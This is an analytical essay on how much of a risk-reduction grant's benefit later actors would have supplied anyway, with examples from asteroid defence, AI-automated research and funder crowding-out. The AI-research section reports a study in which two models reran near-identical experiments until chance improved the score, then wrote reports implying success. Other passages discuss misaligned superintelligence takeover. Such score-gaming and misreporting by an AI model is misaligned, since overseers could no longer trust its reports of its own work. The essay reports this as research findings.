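Tan was right about the older surveys. The number of known objects over 140 metres rose from 9,951 in October 2022, by his count, to 11,373 in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), an increase of almost exactly 500 a year. But a discount of 12.92% a year implies that the remaining risk fell by a third over those 34 months, whereas the number of undiscovered objects fell by only 9%. A constant discount would have overstated the fall in risk in the early years even if both telescopes had been on time, because it includes discoveries by those telescopes before they open.

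The 12.92% a year that Tan expected from Rubin also looks too high. AURA, the association of universities that helps run the observatory, expects it to raise the known share of these objects from about 40% to around 70%. If that takes the full ten years, the undiscovered share will fall by half, or 6.7% a year. Using that rate in Tan's calculation makes permanent protection worth 8.5 years instead of 4.6. NEO Surveyor should speed up discovery once it is working, so the right figure is probably between the two.

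The totals do not yet show Rubin's effect. In the week the survey began, ESA's NEO Coordination Centre counted 41,958 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes and expected rapid growth (*Newsletter July 2026*). By 16 November its count had risen to 43,112, or about eight new asteroids a day, the same rate as in the first half of the year.

The delays matter most for an option that Tan ruled out, which was paying for another telescope. He expected the telescopes already planned to finish the survey before anyone could build a new one. In the terms used here, he thought the window would close before the policy started, which would make its unique share zero. But more than half of the objects were still undiscovered in August 2025, and NEO Surveyor had not yet launched, so a telescope begun in 2022 would very likely have had a unique share above zero.

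Official targets have been no better as forecasts. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 1 km by 2008. Open Philanthropy notes that NASA missed that date but had found 93% by September 2011. In 2005 Congress asked for 90% of the objects over 140 metres by 2020, but astronomers had found only about 45% by August 2025. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, had estimated that even meeting a 2030 target would take $50 million a year, when NASA was spending about $20 million. A funder who relied on Congress's date in 2005 would have assumed a window of 15 years, but it has already lasted 21.

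Astronomers met Congress's target for large, bright objects only about three years late, but they are badly missing its target for small, dark ones, which need new instruments. Two targets are a small sample, but when a forecast depends on hardware that nobody has built, a funder should probably add several years to the official date and include some chance that the hardware never arrives.

### Whether the surveys displace the rocket

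Even with the right dates, the 12.92% discount would not quite measure how much of the standby rocket's benefit the surveys replace. A survey cannot stop an asteroid, but it can make a standby rocket unnecessary by giving enough warning to build a rocket to order. The standby rocket is for objects that surveys have not found in time, so Tan's discount is right only for objects that later surveys will eventually find.

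Tan describes two kinds of target: asteroids over 140 metres that arrive before astronomers have finished cataloguing that size range, and smaller ones that surveys miss because nobody is trying to catalogue them. Better surveys reduce the need for the rocket against the larger asteroids, because they keep reducing the number left to catalogue. Rubin and NEO Surveyor will find some of the smaller ones, but could leave most undiscovered even if they fully meet the 140-metre goal. For this part of the rocket's work, coverage is low, so the unique share is high.

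Tan treats small and large asteroids inconsistently, in effect using small ones to estimate how well the rocket performs and large ones to estimate how much that performance is worth. He calculates the 59% chance of detection on the assumption that the main remaining threat comes from asteroids of 50 to 140 metres. Yet about nine-tenths of the value in his estimate comes from asteroids more than 1.5 km across, which are rare but could kill billions of people.

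The 38.71% has a similar problem, because it reflects the share of all objects over 140 metres that astronomers had found, and they had found a much higher share of the large ones. NASA counts 874 known asteroids over 1 km and estimates that about 50 are left, so nearly 95% are known. Tan's figure for the remaining risk is therefore about eight times too high for large asteroids, which matter most to his estimate.

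Correcting for size lowers G and raises the unique share. If surveys had already dealt with 92% of the risk from large asteroids, allowing for a few failed deflections, and Tan's 38.71% is right for the rest, then about 13% of the original risk remained in 2022, compared with Tan's 61%. Harris's forecast that surveys would cut the remaining toll from 64 deaths a year to 33 gives a rough coverage figure of 48%. The estimate uses a ten-year window and Tan's three small yearly discounts.

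| | Tan | Corrected for size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original risk remaining in 2022 | 61% | 13% |
| G, in years of full benefit | 106 | 22 |
| Unique share | 4.3% | 54% |
| U, in years of full benefit | 4.6 | 12 |

The two corrections largely cancel. U rises to between two and three times Tan's figure, so the lobbying would look about five times as good as the GiveWell charity instead of twice as good. The 54% is rough, since Harris did not estimate the toll the way Tan did. But the reason for it is sound, because the discount assumes that the surveys will eventually find everything, while Harris expected about half of the remaining risk to be left after them.

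The corrected figures are less encouraging for a funder who cares about existential risk, because almost half of the remaining 13% comes from asteroids too small to threaten humanity's survival. These are also the asteroids for which the rocket most clearly averts risk that nothing later would have averted. One of them could destroy a city, which is a good reason for a government to act, but they add almost nothing to existential risk.

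About 50 large asteroids remain undiscovered, and they are the kind that new telescopes find most easily. If later surveys cover 90% of the risk from them after ten years, the rocket's unique share of that risk over a century is 19%. It is also doubtful that the rocket could stop them. Tan's 98% estimate is based on the success rates of NASA's crewed flights and SpaceX's launches, and on DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into a small asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. None of these involved deflecting an object more than a kilometre wide at short notice. An earlier NASA study, which Open Philanthropy quotes, found that 30–80% of potentially hazardous objects were in orbits beyond the reach of current or planned launch systems.

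Comets may be the exception, because they spend most of their time far from the Sun, where telescopes can hardly see them. A better asteroid survey would therefore do little to replace a rocket as a defence against them. Whether a rocket could do anything about a comet with only months of warning is a separate question that affects G.

Another standby rocket would displace this one more directly than any survey would. The Washington Times quotes Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, as saying in February 2026 that there is no second DART "just lying around" and that nobody could have deflected 2024 YR4 if it had been heading for Earth. China plans a deflection test in 2027. Tan gives no weight to the chance that governments will become keener on planetary defence as they get richer. That has proved reasonable over three or four years, but zero seems too low over the endless horizon he uses.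 If somebody else had a 2% chance each year of building a standby rocket, that alone would make the expected window about 50 years, and the unique share over a century would be at most 43%.

### Finding the largest asteroids

In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) looks back at asteroid surveys. By the time he wrote, astronomers had very probably found every near-Earth asteroid of 10 km or more, the size that might cause human extinction. He asks how valuable it was to learn whether any of them would hit us within a century.

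He puts the cost of the surveys at $600 million. Before them, the chance of such an impact in the next century was about 1 in 1.5 million. He assumes that an impact would have at least a 1% chance of causing extinction and that humanity's future on Earth would hold 10^14 lives, so an impact costs 10^12 lives in expectation. For the chance that early detection would avert the damage, he uses a placeholder of 1 in 20. The cost per life saved is then:

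$600 million ÷ (1/1,500,000 × 10^12 × 1/20) = $18,000

Newberry doesn't model later detection, so he credits the surveys with reducing risk over the whole century, as if nobody else would have looked for these asteroids. In the window formula, this means setting W equal to H, which makes the unique share 100%.

That is hard to believe of the largest and brightest objects. The European Space Agency notes in *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* that the biggest asteroids are the easiest to spot and many were among the first found. Rubin would also have been a strong later safeguard, since astronomers wanted it for studying dark energy and exploding stars as well as for finding asteroids. Suppose the surveys had never started in the mid-1990s and Rubin had found all the largest asteroids by 2030. An impact before about 2035 would still have come too soon for a mission that takes five years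 to prepare. The window is therefore about 40 years, the unique share is 40%, and the cost per life rises to $45,000.

This does not change Newberry's conclusion. He compares his result with the value government programmes place on a life, roughly $9 million, which is still 200 times more than $45,000. His other assumptions matter far more. If humanity spread through the solar system, the future might hold 10^27 lives, and the cost per life would be 10 trillion times lower. The 1 in 20 figure is also a guess, which he chose partly because nobody has ever averted an impact.

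Displacement matters more for the asteroids that are left. Newberry estimates that finding them might cost $1.2 billion, or just under $1,800 per life saved. That is a tenth of the cost per life for the asteroids already found, even though the total cost is twice as high and he puts the remaining risk at 1 in 150 million, a hundred times lower than before. The cost per life is lower because the new calculation leaves out both the 1 in 20 and the 1% chance of extinction. He describes the 1 in 150 million as the chance of an impact that leads to extinction, which would explain leaving out the 1%. But 1% of the original 1 in 1.5 million is also 1 in 150 million, so on that reading the surveys would not have lowered the risk at all.

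With both factors restored, the cost is $3.6 million per life, still below $9 million. This figure assumes that nobody else would find these asteroids, but Rubin is already searching the southern sky every few nights, and NEO Surveyor will look for the dark objects that Rubin misses. If they would find the remaining large asteroids only five years later than a new $1.2 billion programme, the programme's unique share over a century is 5%, and each life saved costs $72 million.

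## When more capable AI would do the same work later

AI could replace work on almost any risk, because much of what funders pay for is research, and AI models are getting better at research. A new telescope, by comparison, can replace little besides work on asteroids. AI models may make today's research so cheap that somebody would soon do it even if nobody funded it now. Further ahead, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost every task) might eliminate risks such as engineered pandemics, provided it was aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people want.

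### Why a head start may not last

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up AI applications that lower existential risk, such as forecasting tools, treaty verification and systems that detect new pathogens. The paper was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle rapid AI progress. General progress in AI will eventually produce many of these applications, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important one forward by decades. The gain might be only weeks or months for the most profitable or fashionable applications, and many months or even years for those that companies neglect.

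Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives three reasons why the gains may be small. Companies have already taken many of the best opportunities. If a philanthropist pays for an application, investors may put less into it, so the grant pays for work they would have funded. And as AI automates development, anyone may be able to reproduce the result later for very little money.

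These reasons belong in different parts of a funder's estimate. Products that companies have already built lower G, as existing bunkers do for refuges. If the grant causes investors to withdraw, this crowding out raises D by an amount that depends on how they react. Cheap reproduction also raises D, but by an amount that depends on the technology. A funder who groups these effects together as "the market will do it" can easily subtract the same thing twice.

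Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think early work is still worth funding if the head start comes at a crucial time or lasts reasonably long. A head start of a few months can be crucial if it puts a protective technology ahead of a dangerous one. Suppose an AI model that can guide an amateur through building a pandemic virus is equally likely to appear in any month of the next two years. A better system for screening orders of genetic material will be ready in month 12 without a grant and in month 9 with one, and it prevents a catastrophe only if it is ready before the model appears.

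The grant then makes the difference if the model appears between months 9 and 12, which has a 12.5% chance. If nobody else would have built the system, the grant would have made the difference if the model appeared any time after month 9, which has a 62.5% chance. The unique share is therefore 12.5/62.5, or 20%. If a hazard stayed the same for a century, a three-month head start would have a unique share of 0.25%.

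The funder in this example knows only that the dangerous model will appear soon. If it were equally likely to appear in any month of the next 20 years, the unique share would fall to 1.3%. So the argument from crucial timing is strong for dangers that are probably close, but weak for those that might come at any time.

Training data can provide a persistent lead, because a well-chosen dataset can help train several generations of AI models, whereas software written around one model is often useless once the next comes out. A tool that works a little earlier can also produce data that improves its successor. If the hazard is steady, a dataset that keeps pathogen detection ahead for three years provides six times the unique risk reduction of software that keeps it equally far ahead for six months. But persistence seems the harder condition to meet, because investors and automation both tend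 to close any lead.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also describe where these forces are weaker. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and they do little for applications that few customers would pay for. Automation will also be slower where work needs human participants or experiments on living things. By this reasoning, AI should take longer to automate a trial of a pandemic vaccine than the computer modelling used to design the vaccine.

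### The chance of working on the wrong thing

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord gave another reason to leave research until later. The details of a distant threat are hard to make out, a problem he called nearsightedness. He imagined someone who spent a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

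This does not imply a unique share of 10%. If she worked on the wrong risk, her research achieved little even if nobody ever repeated it, so it had a low G. Only work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway counts as displacement. Ord also compares research now with research later, whereas U compares a grant with no grant. A grant could have a unique share of 100% and still achieve a tenth of what the same money would achieve in 2040. That would be a good reason to save the money, but it would not show that the grant achieves nothing.

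Ord exempted several kinds of early work from this discount. Training and efforts to change a field's direction do more good the sooner they happen. An early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to go through many stages in order, so people who start late can't catch up just by hiring more staff. He therefore recommended doing more of this preparation over the following decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks to later decades.

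That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. His March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives his own median for transformative AI as 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He now adds that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected today than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

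The long tail of late dates has a large effect on displacement. Suppose that transformative AI would end some steady hazard as soon as it arrived. The unique share then depends on the expected window before arrival, not the median. Ord's median implies a window of 12 years, which would make the unique share over a century 12%. Filling in the dates smoothly between his three figures gives an expected window of roughly 30 years, even with every date beyond a century counted as 100 years, so the unique share is about 30%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early, has a median of 2030 but still gives more than a 10% chance that AI will not match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until after 2050.

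### Which problems can wait

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, looks at which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today will help only until that happens. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late, though they would like at least a few people to develop expertise.

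They give several reasons why other problems can't wait.

| Why later AI could not do the work | Example |
|---|---|
| The danger comes first | A small group uses moderately capable AI to seize a country |
| The opportunity closes | Governments are setting rules on autonomous weapons now |
| People and institutions are slow | Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve fixed terms |
| Agreement is possible only while the winner is unknown | The United States and China promise to share power |

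In the first example, the people who had seized the country would control the later superintelligence, so it couldn't restore the balance of power. In the last example, a country that could still lose might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of having all of it, but once it has won, it no longer gains anything by sharing.

Displacement is close to zero for this kind of work, but G may be small for the same reason. A winner with nothing to gain from sharing power would also have a reason to break its promise, and the loser might not be able to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI will make binding commitments possible, though that technology might not be ready in time. A funder shouldn't favour an agreement merely because AI could never replace it. An agreement that lowers risk by 0.05 pp does less than a policy that lowers risk by 1 pp and has 90% of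 that displaced, because the policy still averts 0.1 pp.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend helping people to use advanced AI as soon as it becomes useful. When they wrote, civil servants in sensitive American and British posts couldn't easily use the most powerful models. Suppose that from year 10, AI could prevent most pandemics, but procurement rules would stop officials from using it until year 12. A grant that got the rules changed in time would uniquely address two years of pandemic risk.

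The formula U = G × (1 − D) doesn't work for this grant. If the AI never arrived, changing the rules would achieve nothing, so G is zero and the formula gives zero for any value of D. But U is above zero. The funder has to estimate U directly, from how long officials would otherwise go without the AI and how much risk it would remove in that time.

### How cheaply AI can repeat research now

Some research is already much cheaper to do with AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Each run could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 human experts to work with the same coding AI and limits, and used the best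 expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as these experts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

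Other results in the study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems also came with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component. But none of the experts' submissions had one either, so this may reflect the problems more than the models.

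Owen and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models to invent something as good as a training method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

This test comes close to measuring displacement directly. It put the models where they would have been if nobody had funded the human researchers, and checked whether they would reach the same result anyway. They mostly didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for slower training, seemingly by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that implied success. Somebody would have to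 check such work, which adds to the cost of repeating research with AI.

Owen and Bye also tried newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. These still did not match the method, which suggests that carrying out an idea is difficult even for a model trained on it. This test is less useful for judging displacement, because without the original grant there would be no paper in the training data.

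The experiment covers only one method, and AI companies have already released better models than the two in the main test. But other evidence points the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the claim in its title on two case studies, though it accepts that AI agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Models are also weak at choosing which safety research to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. The estimated rate for another human researcher was 77%, and a coin toss would score 50%.

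AI will probably take over work with a clear score well before it takes over coming up with new ideas. A grant to make a pathogen detector more accurate on a standard test might fund work that AI would otherwise do only a year or two later. AI would probably take longer to become able to work out what the detector should look for.

How much longer this takes depends on whether recent progress continues. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in leading AI companies as it did on the small, easily scored problems they studied.

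If a research project has no customers, a fall in its price from $9,123 to $282 doesn't mean that anyone will pay for it, so displacement could stay low for years after the work becomes easy to automate. The funder could still save money by waiting and paying for the automated version. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that people who can realistically wait and have work done cheaply later can concentrate on other things in the meantime. That works only if nobody needs the results sooner.

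### If superintelligence removed the other risks

An aligned superintelligence could make far more than research redundant. It might shut down dangerous biological research, or develop countermeasures that stop any deadly infection from spreading. If it arrived in year 10, drug stockpiles and sewage monitoring would uniquely address only the pandemic risk of the first ten years. Some people conclude that humanity should hurry to build it, because people remain exposed to other risks until it arrives. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, an essay from 2026, describes this argument and rejects it.

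Given Ord's estimates of 3% for the risk from engineered pandemics and 10% for the risk from AI, hurrying to build an aligned superintelligence seems likely to add more risk than it averts. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, getting there a year sooner would avert about 0.03 percentage points. Hurrying would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk from AI by less than that, from 10% to below 10.03%. Even if the next few years carry ten times the average pandemic risk, the risk from AI would have to stay below 10.3%.

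The claim about displacement could be true even if hurrying is a mistake. The essay's main objection to relying on superintelligence is that AI will make pathogens more dangerous before it can protect anyone from them. Nobody knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but somebody might by 2036 if AI produces a century of biological progress in ten years. Models that refuse to help with weapons wouldn't prevent this, because general advances in biology would also bring the knowledge closer.

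AI progress that makes pathogens easier to build makes work on pandemics more valuable, even if superintelligence will soon end the risk. Suppose a policy halves a yearly risk of 0.01% and superintelligence ends the risk in year 10. U is then about 0.05 pp. If AI raises the yearly risk fivefold during those ten years, U is about 0.25 pp. To estimate G, a funder should leave out the superintelligence's protection but include the AI progress that raises the risk, since the policy would not affect that progress.

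A lack of expertise may not be what holds attackers back, however. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. This is good evidence that few skilled people want to attack with existing weapons. It is weaker evidence about a pathogen that nobody can yet make, because a single attacker might be enough.

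The essay also questions whether superintelligence could remove the risk in an acceptable way. It argues that if people remain in control of science, some of them could use advanced biology to make weapons, while handing all of science to AI would mean giving up control of our future. This choice seems too stark, since the essay doesn't show that defences would fail to stop most attacks if people kept control. But partial protection is a reason to expect less displacement, as it is when asteroid surveys miss some objects.

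The superintelligence may also be misaligned, or may not arrive at all. The next table uses invented probabilities for each case and assumes a policy that lowers pandemic risk by the same small amount each year for a century. In the misaligned case, the AI takes over as soon as it arrives, leaving nobody for the policy to protect. The last two columns count the years in which the policy lowers the risk.

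| What happens | Chance | Years if superintelligence gave no protection | Years that are unique to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence in year 10 | 60% | 100 | 10 |
| Misaligned superintelligence in year 10 | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| No superintelligence this century | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| Average | | 82 | 28 |

The unique share is 28/82, or 34%, more than three times the share a funder would calculate by assuming an aligned superintelligence in year 10. Of the 28 unique years, 20 come from the one-in-five chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century. The chance of misalignment doesn't affect the average of 28 unique years, because the policy's unique work ends in year 10 whether or not the superintelligence is aligned.

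Misalignment does affect what those years are worth, since averting a pandemic in year 5 would then give humanity only five more years before the takeover. The essay suggests that misalignment is most likely when superintelligence comes quickly. A short gap between AI that can do biology and AI that can control everything leaves little time for a pandemic, but also little time to solve alignment. Superintelligence may therefore be least likely to be aligned in the cases where it would displace pandemic work soonest.

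## How other funders and developers respond to a policy

Other funders, governments and companies can see what a funder has done and react to it, whereas the date a telescope opens rarely depends on whether somebody has paid for a rocket. They may do less because somebody has already paid (crowding out), as investors may when a philanthropist funds an AI application. They may do more because the policy has shown that the work is possible (crowding in), or they may carry on as before.

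Suppose a hazard carries a 0.01% risk each year, and a policy would cut that risk by a tenth. Without the policy, others would build a safeguard that ends the hazard in year 20, so the world would face 0.20 percentage points of risk in total. If no safeguard ever came, the policy would avert 0.10 percentage points over a century, which is G. The policy's effect on when the safeguard arrives matters more than the risk the policy removes directly.

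| How others respond | Safeguard arrives | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| They speed up | Year 10 | 0.110 pp | −10% |
| They carry on as before | Year 20 | 0.020 pp | 80% |
| They ease off a little | Year 22 | 0.002 pp | 98% |
| They ease off more | Year 25 | −0.025 pp | 125% |

As in the earlier 100-year example, D can exceed 100% or fall below zero once the policy affects the safeguard. Suppose a policy removes a fraction f of the yearly risk, and a complete safeguard would otherwise arrive in year W. The policy does net harm if it delays the safeguard past year W/(1 − f), which here is just after year 22. A policy that removed 90% of the yearly risk would still do some good even if it delayed the safeguard to year 199. So crowding out is most dangerous for weak policies, especially ones that let a government announce that it has dealt with the problem.

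A weak policy can also make a better one less likely. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers ways for the US government to slow the development of the most capable AI. Its preferred scheme would cap the existential risk that each company may run, as judged by outside assessors. The group warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a poor version of the scheme could crowd out approaches that are harder to game. As an illustration, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed and around 40% under a good scheme.

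Suppose a poor scheme would lower the risk from 75% to 70%, so G is 5 pp. Without it, the government has a 50% chance of adopting a good scheme, and the expected risk is 57.5%. If adopting the poor scheme cuts that chance to 40%, the expected risk is 58%. U is then −0.5 pp and D is 110%, even though the poor scheme would lower risk by itself.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

How much these responses matter depends partly on how long other people have to respond. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety research for two scenarios. Roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years in the early scenario, S, and 20 to 70 years from now in the late scenario, L. The paper gives two answers to how valuable a little extra work on each would be, based on opposite assumptions about how other people respond.

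Both models assume that we don't know how hard the problem is. If it might take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year is worth about 100 times less in the larger field. The value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work that people will have done by the time they need the answer.

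In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work anyone else does. The value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, r is the total past and future work on it, and n is how relevant today's work would turn out to be, given the nearsightedness that Ord described.

In the second model, work attracts more work. A field that is 1% bigger today stays 1% bigger until the deadline, however far off that is. Since each 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success, the date no longer matters. What matters is h, the work people have already done, because the same extra effort is a larger percentage of a smaller field:

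v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. Eight people estimated the first ratio and five estimated each of the others.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
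| r(L)/r(S) | Total work by the deadline, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is about three times as valuable. The second model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so that work is about two-thirds as valuable.

Displacement, an idea Cotton-Barratt doesn't use, explains why the two models give different answers. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years so far, all equally relevant, and will do another 900 before the deadline. In the first model, one extra year adds a thousandth to the total. It would add a hundredth if nobody else ever did any more, so the unique share is 10%, the work done so far divided by the total by the deadline. In the second model, the extra year attracts others and grows into ten by the deadline. Ten years out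 of 1,000 is again a hundredth, so the effort that the extra year attracts exactly makes up for the effort that would have come anyway, and the unique share is 100%.

The second model therefore gives the same answer as comparing G for the two kinds of work, if an extra year today is as relevant as the average past year. Dividing 3.3 by 0.66 then gives the ratio of the unique shares in the first model, so by the median estimates, work on the early scenario had a unique share five times as large as work on the late one.

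Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that neither model describes a real field, and he expects the truth to be somewhere between them. Some people would have joined AI safety whatever earlier researchers did, because AI was improving, but others joined because somebody had already shown there were questions to work on. He also concludes that work on the late scenario is useful mainly for attracting more people, and that anyone doing it should design it for that purpose.

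The inputs are a few colleagues' guesses from 2015, when "soon" meant before 2035, and they are weak evidence even for that year. The probabilities in particular look out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the other medians still hold, work on the early one is 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. Work on the early scenario is then more valuable in both models, and this remains true in the second whenever the early scenario is more than a third as likely as the late one.

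A risk that arrives early leaves other people less time to step in. If two risks attract the same interest each year, work on the earlier one therefore has a larger unique share, meaning the share of the averted risk that nothing later would have averted. The earlier risk isn't necessarily the better one to fund, because it may also be less likely or harder to reduce.

### How GiveWell adjusts for other funders

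Cotton-Barratt's models cover a whole field, whereas a funder usually has to judge one grant. GiveWell estimates for each grant how likely it is that someone else would have paid, and what that money would otherwise have done. It calls the displacement of other funders "funging", from "fungibility". If q is the chance that another funder would have paid for the same work, and k is the value of that funder's next-best use of the money relative to this one, then:

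Unique share = (1 − q) + q × k

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives figures for a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. In Sokoto, Nigeria, GiveWell thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if GiveWell didn't. In Togo, it puts the chance at 65%. It estimates that those funders' money would otherwise do about 14% as much good as it would in the programme. The formula gives a unique share of about 83% in Sokoto and 44% in Togo, ignoring any chance that Togo's government would pay.

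In Sokoto, GiveWell rates the programme at about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but in Togo at only 11 times. Without the adjustment for what other funders would do, the figures would be roughly 36 and 25. That adjustment therefore accounts for most of the relative gap.

How another funder would use the money it saves can matter as much as the chance that it would have funded the project. Suppose there is a 65% chance that someone else would have funded a pandemic project. If the other funder is a foundation that works only on existential risk, and its next project is 80% as good, the unique share is 87%. If it is a government that would spend the money on road repairs instead, the unique share is 35%.

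Small donors who follow a large funder often replace some of its spending on a project. GiveWell (2021) describes a donor who gives $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, malaria nets, so the donor has in effect bought nets. Similarly, if a large existential-risk funder already intends to pay for a project, a donor who gives to it is in effect funding that funder's next choice.

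Crowding in needs the same correction in the other direction, because the people it attracts would otherwise have been doing something else. In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which leads the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its money to save 250 lives, so GiveWell counts the charity's effect as 750 lives for $5,000, or $6.67 per life. Ignoring the 250 lives would give $5 per life, and counting both parties' spending against all 1,000 lives would give $10. How the charity and the government should divide the credit is a separate question.

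Cotton-Barratt's second model in effect leaves out the 250 lives, because it counts every newcomer to a field as a pure gain. If a grant for AI safety attracts ten researchers who would otherwise have done half as much good working on pandemics, the net gain is equivalent to five researchers, though the model would count ten.

Compared with counting everyone's costs equally, these corrections changed GiveWell's 2018 cost-effectiveness estimates by amounts ranging from a 20% reduction for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, to a doubling for a deworming charity. The deworming estimate doubled because governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs of the charity's programmes and would otherwise have put most of those resources to less valuable uses.

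When a reader asked where figures such as 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has sometimes checked such guesses by looking at what happened to programmes it decided not to fund. It also cites an analysis of bed-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not fund. Some of these distributions were paid for by other funders, who would otherwise have supported less valuable programmes. This is part of the evidence for the penalty, although GiveWell still estimated about a 40% chance that the next distribution would go unfunded.

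Following up rejected proposals is the closest a funder can easily get to seeing what would happen without its money. But funders don't reject proposals at random. If other funders see the same flaws, they will also stay away, and the first funder will underestimate displacement. It will overestimate displacement if it rejected proposals because someone else seemed keen to fund them. Comparing proposals that narrowly missed the cut with those that narrowly made it would reduce both biases.

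An existential-risk funder could do this cheaply by recording every proposal it turns down and checking a few years later which ones went ahead. It should also record when they started, because if a project starts three years late, only the original grant would have averted the risk during those three years. GiveWell's formula has no term for this delay, and its 2018 method also left out the chance that governments would eventually take over a programme that a charity had shown to work. For work on existential risk, where a grant may be meant to start a field, that omission could be larger than everything else in the estimate.

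### Anthropic delays a training run

Competing companies have stronger reasons than charities to react to one another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said the main aims were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

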